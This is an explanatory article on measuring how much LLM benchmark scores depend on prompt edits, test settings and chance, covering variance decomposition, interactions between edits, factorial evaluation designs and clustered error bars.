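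Running each version twice is enough to estimate the randomness. If a model has probability p of answering a version correctly, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is twice the variance between runs. That variance is therefore half the disagreement rate. If reruns in a larger table with the same variances disagreed on 5% of the cells, randomness would account for 0.025 of the 0.0625, leaving 0.0375 for the edits. Their share would fall from 27% to 16%.

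### What fifteen edits did to eight models

Romanou and colleagues used 15 edits of four kinds. The edits changed words or spacing, padded the prompt with characters such as quotation marks, added text such as a persona or an emotional phrase, or paraphrased the question. GPT-5 judged that only 5 of 2,400 questions with the riskiest word-level edits had lost information needed for the answer. Three experts who checked smaller samples agreed with its judgments 94% of the time.

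Average performance fell by as much as about 21%. Llama 3.1 8B had a drop of roughly this size, from 43.5% to 21.9%, when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. When the prompt included solved examples, the same edit lowered its score from 33.1% to 10.7%. Guessing among four or five options would score higher than 10.7%, so many of the model's replies probably contained no valid answer. The quotation marks may have disrupted the format of its replies more than its grasp of the questions.

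For most of the six open-weight models, the edits accounted for about half of the variance. The total variance was smaller for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the edits accounted for more than a quarter of it. The table shows how many percentage points the most damaging edit of each kind took off these two models' scores, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Kind of edit | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning |
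|---|---|---|
| Words and spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Padding | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added text | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These are worst cases, and the row for words and spacing had more chances to include a bad one because it covers six edits, while the other rows cover three each. The average loss over those six edits was 3.2 points for Claude and 5.5 for GPT-5. The typing errors were also frequent. Each word had a 50% chance of getting one, although the program left mathematical expressions unchanged.

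GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, a setting that many testers use to save computing power. It scored 74.0% on the unedited questions, below the 75.7% of Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, so these results are weak evidence of GPT-5's full ability. Its score also fell by strangely similar amounts, between 3.5 and 5.7 points, on ten of the 12 edits other than padding. One of those ten edits, adding extra spaces around punctuation, lowered Claude's score by only 0.2 points. Most of the edited runs may have differed from the original run in some way unrelated to the edits. Rerunning the unedited questions would help to check this.

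The finding that one edit changes the ranking in 63% of cases applies only to the six open-weight models, and any change in their order counts, even a swap between two that are almost tied. The rank correlation between the old and new orders is more informative. A correlation of 1 means that the order is the same, and swapping two neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. When the prompts had no solved examples, splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation gave average correlations of about 0.9, so the order changed little. Padding with quotation marks gave 0.67, and padding with new lines gave 0.63. Qwen3-8B led Qwen3-4B by 2.8 points on the original questions but trailed it by 6.5 when the prompts were padded with quotation marks.

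On tests without answer options, some edits interfered with the task itself. Qwen3-32B solved 37.2% of HumanEval programming tasks before edits to words and spacing but only 0.9% after, because it copied the misplaced spaces into its code, which then failed to run. By contrast, adding text raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on GSM8K from 53.8% to 65.6%.

### When two edits interact

Real users make several mistakes at once, and two edits together can do more harm than their separate effects suggest. Suppose a model's accuracy is as follows:

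| | No quotation marks | Quotation marks |
|---|---|---|
| No typing errors | 90 | 84 |
| Typing errors | 86 | 70 |

Typing errors alone cost 4 points and quotation marks alone cost 6. If the losses simply added up, the model would score 80% with both edits, but it scores 70%. The difference is the interaction:

interaction = 70 − 86 − 84 + 90 = −10 points

When two edits interact, the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. Typing errors lower the score by 4 points without quotation marks and by 14 with them. The main effect of typing errors is the average of these two drops, 9 points, and the main effect of quotation marks is (6 + 16)/2 = 11 points. A tester who tries one edit at a time would report drops of 4 and 6 points, and would underestimate the combined effect on a model whose inputs often contain both edits.

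The variance between the four scores also splits into parts. Their mean is 82.5 and their variance is 56.75. With equal numbers in each cell, a main effect contributes the square of half its size and the interaction the square of a quarter of its size:

56.75 = 4.5² (typing errors) + 5.5² (quotation marks) + 2.5² (interaction) = 20.25 + 30.25 + 6.25

The interaction accounts for only 11% of this variance, even though it doubles the loss when both edits occur.

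Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to MMLU questions for Qwen3-8B, and some pairs lowered accuracy by up to about 45%. That looks larger than the sum of two separate losses, which would suggest that the edits interact. The two most damaging edits for this model, quotation marks and typing errors, lowered its scores by an average of 16.5 and 8.5 points across six benchmarks. The order of the edits also mattered, possibly because the later edit acts on text that the earlier one has changed. For example, a program that splits words before adding typing errors has more words to damage.

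The effect of an edit can also depend on the test settings. Three word-level edits lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 93.02% to 90.64% when it wrote out its reasoning, and from 92.00% to 89.21% when it did not. The loss was 0.41 points larger without written reasoning (2.79 versus 2.38 points). With almost 250,000 answers, this difference is statistically significant, but it is too small to matter much in practice.

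### Random combinations

The Unbiased Evaluator draws a random permitted combination of BOAT edits for each question. The average is fair because nobody chooses which questions get the troublesome combinations and every model gets the same mixture. Drawing separately for each question also makes the score depend less on luck. If a random setting raises or lowers accuracy by 10 points, a single draw for the whole test leaves the score 10 points off, while separate draws for 1,000 questions leave a typical error of about 10/√1000 ≈ 0.3 points.

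The average doesn't show which edit caused the loss. If a program added typing errors to half of the questions and, independently, quotation marks to half, the model in the example, which typing errors affect a great deal, would average 82.5%. A model unaffected by typing errors would have the same average if it scored 90% without quotation marks and 75% with them.

To tell them apart, testers have to record which edits each question received and fit a model such as

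accuracy = b₀ + b₁ · T + b₂ · Q + b₃ · T · Q

where T is 1 if the question has typing errors and Q is 1 if it has quotation marks. In the example, b₀ is 90, b₁ is −4, b₂ is −6 and b₃, the interaction, is −10. Chen and colleagues could fit a larger version to their own records. No analysis could recover every effect, though. BOAT never removes an answer without also offering the reply that no option is correct, so the effect of removal alone is out of reach.

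Testers also need to plan how many questions to use. With 1,000 questions, each asked once, and an accuracy of about 80%, a main effect compares 500 questions with 500 others and has a standard error of 2.5 points. The interaction compares four groups of 250 and has a standard error of 5.1 points, so an interaction of 10 points would be only about two standard errors from zero. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. Asking every question in all four versions is more efficient, because the groups then don't differ in difficulty.

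*Legal RAG Bench* (2026) applies such an analysis to systems that search legal documents and then have a language model write an answer. It pairs each of three search models with each of two language models. The choice of language model had no detectable effect on how often the answers were correct. It did affect groundedness, which is whether the retrieved documents support the answer, and the size of that effect depended on the search model. Chance alone would produce an interaction this strong less than 2% of the time. Someone choosing a language model by its average groundedness could therefore pick the wrong one for their search system. According to the paper, most evaluators neither test for interactions nor report them.

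### Settings as part of the experiment

*Beyond Benchmarks*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, extends this design from the wording of questions to the whole test. A score depends on the model, but also on the dataset, the prompting method, the rules the model uses to pick words, and the software and hardware. According to the paper, such choices can move accuracy by up to 70% and even reverse the ranking of models. The same model can score anywhere from near zero to about 90%, depending on factors such as the question format, whether the prompt asks for step-by-step thinking, and how long an answer may be.

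The framework combines a causal model of the test with a factorial experiment, in which testers vary several components together and calculate main effects and interactions, as in the table of typing errors and quotation marks. BenchCouncil's *LLM Evaluatology*, the framework's website, counts ten components and objects to the usual practice of varying one at a time. Its leaderboard defines three tests:

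| Test | Questions | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | original | default |
| SCS | original | sampled from all configurations |
| A-SCS | original and new variants, or variants alone | sampled from all configurations |

Comparing Original with SCS would show how far the default settings raise or lower a model's score. Comparing SCS with A-SCS would show the effect of changing the questions, averaged over many settings so that the result wouldn't depend on one favourable prompt. *Beyond Benchmarks* takes failures on altered questions as a sign of memorisation, but sampling the settings doesn't rule out other explanations for them.

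Even with two options for each of ten components, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. *Pimp My LLM* (2026), which looks for good settings for running models, uses a method from software testing to pick a small set of configurations in which every pair of options from different components occurs together at least once. Six configurations are enough for this example. Such a set can expose a pair of settings that breaks the test, but six results are too few to measure all 45 pairwise interactions between components.

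The 70% swing is the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so it can only grow as testers try more configurations. Some settings make a fair test impossible. If a length limit cuts a model off before it reaches its answer, a score near zero doesn't measure what the model knows. But ordinary choices can also have large effects. In one experiment in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026), switching between multiple-choice and free-form answers changed accuracy by 64 points. Using the wrong chat template, the markers that separate the turns of a conversation, lowered the score by about 5 points. The faulty template came with the copy of the model that the researchers had downloaded.

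Averaging over settings also doesn't give a neutral measure of ability, because someone has to choose how much weight each setting gets. Suppose model A scores 90% with a generous length limit and 10% with a tight one, while model B scores 70% and 60%. With equal weights, B scores higher, 65% to 50%. If the weights follow usage and nine in ten users set a generous limit, A scores higher, 82% to 69%. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* argues that pooled results mean little unless testers state which configurations the results cover and in what proportions.

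### What to report in place of one number

A useful report gives the score on the original questions along with figures that show how much it depends on wording, settings and chance. For an invented model and a test of 1,000 questions, it might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 84%, standard error 1.2 points |
| Accuracy over 15 named answer-preserving edits | average 80%, lowest 73% with quotation marks |
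| Disagreement between two random versions of a question | 12% |
| Disagreement between two identical runs | 4% |
| Accuracy after answer-changing edits | 71% |
| Replies with no readable answer, and refusals | 2% and 1% |
| Settings | model version, date, prompt, solved examples, reasoning level, temperature, length limit |

The variance due to the edits is half the gap between the two disagreement rates, or 0.04. The total variance at 80% accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so the edits account for 25% of it. The lowest score should be reported with the edit that produced it, because a model that fails only on prompts in quotation marks may still suit most users.

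Accuracy and stability need to be reported separately because one can change without the other. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) compared ways of asking MMLU questions. When GPT-4.1 mini used reasoning instead of answering directly, the share of its answers that changed with the order of the options fell by 2.3 percentage points, while its accuracy rose by only 0.3 points, which could be chance.

Error bars have to account for versions of the same question being related. Treating 15 versions of 1,000 questions as 15,000 separate questions would give the 80% average a standard error of 0.3 points, while grouping the versions by question gives about 1.0. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) provides formulas for such clustered errors and recommends comparing models question by question. Suppose one model scores 84% and another 82% on the same 1,000 questions, with 60 that only the better model gets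 right and 40 that only the other does. The standard error of the 2-point lead is 1.0 point if the tester pairs the results by question and 1.7 if the tester treats the two scores as independent.

These formulas are unreliable on short tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova) advises against the usual error bars for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. A model that solves all 30 problems in a competition would get a standard error of zero, as if it could never fail.

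Researchers should also report how they average scores and which questions they exclude. Romanou and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on unedited questions as 78.6% in their main results and 92.0% in their analysis of reasoning. The lower figure is an equally weighted average of six benchmarks. The higher one appears to pool all the questions, so large benchmarks count for more, and it excludes questions whose answers the program could not extract.

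Other researchers can check such figures only if they have the test materials. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) propose a standard list of what testers should publish for systems with several stages, including the prompts, the settings of any automatic judge, the documents that the system searched, and the intermediate outputs. For edited benchmarks, the list should also include every edited question with its new gold answer and a record of its edits, so that others can estimate the separate effects that cannot be seen in an average.
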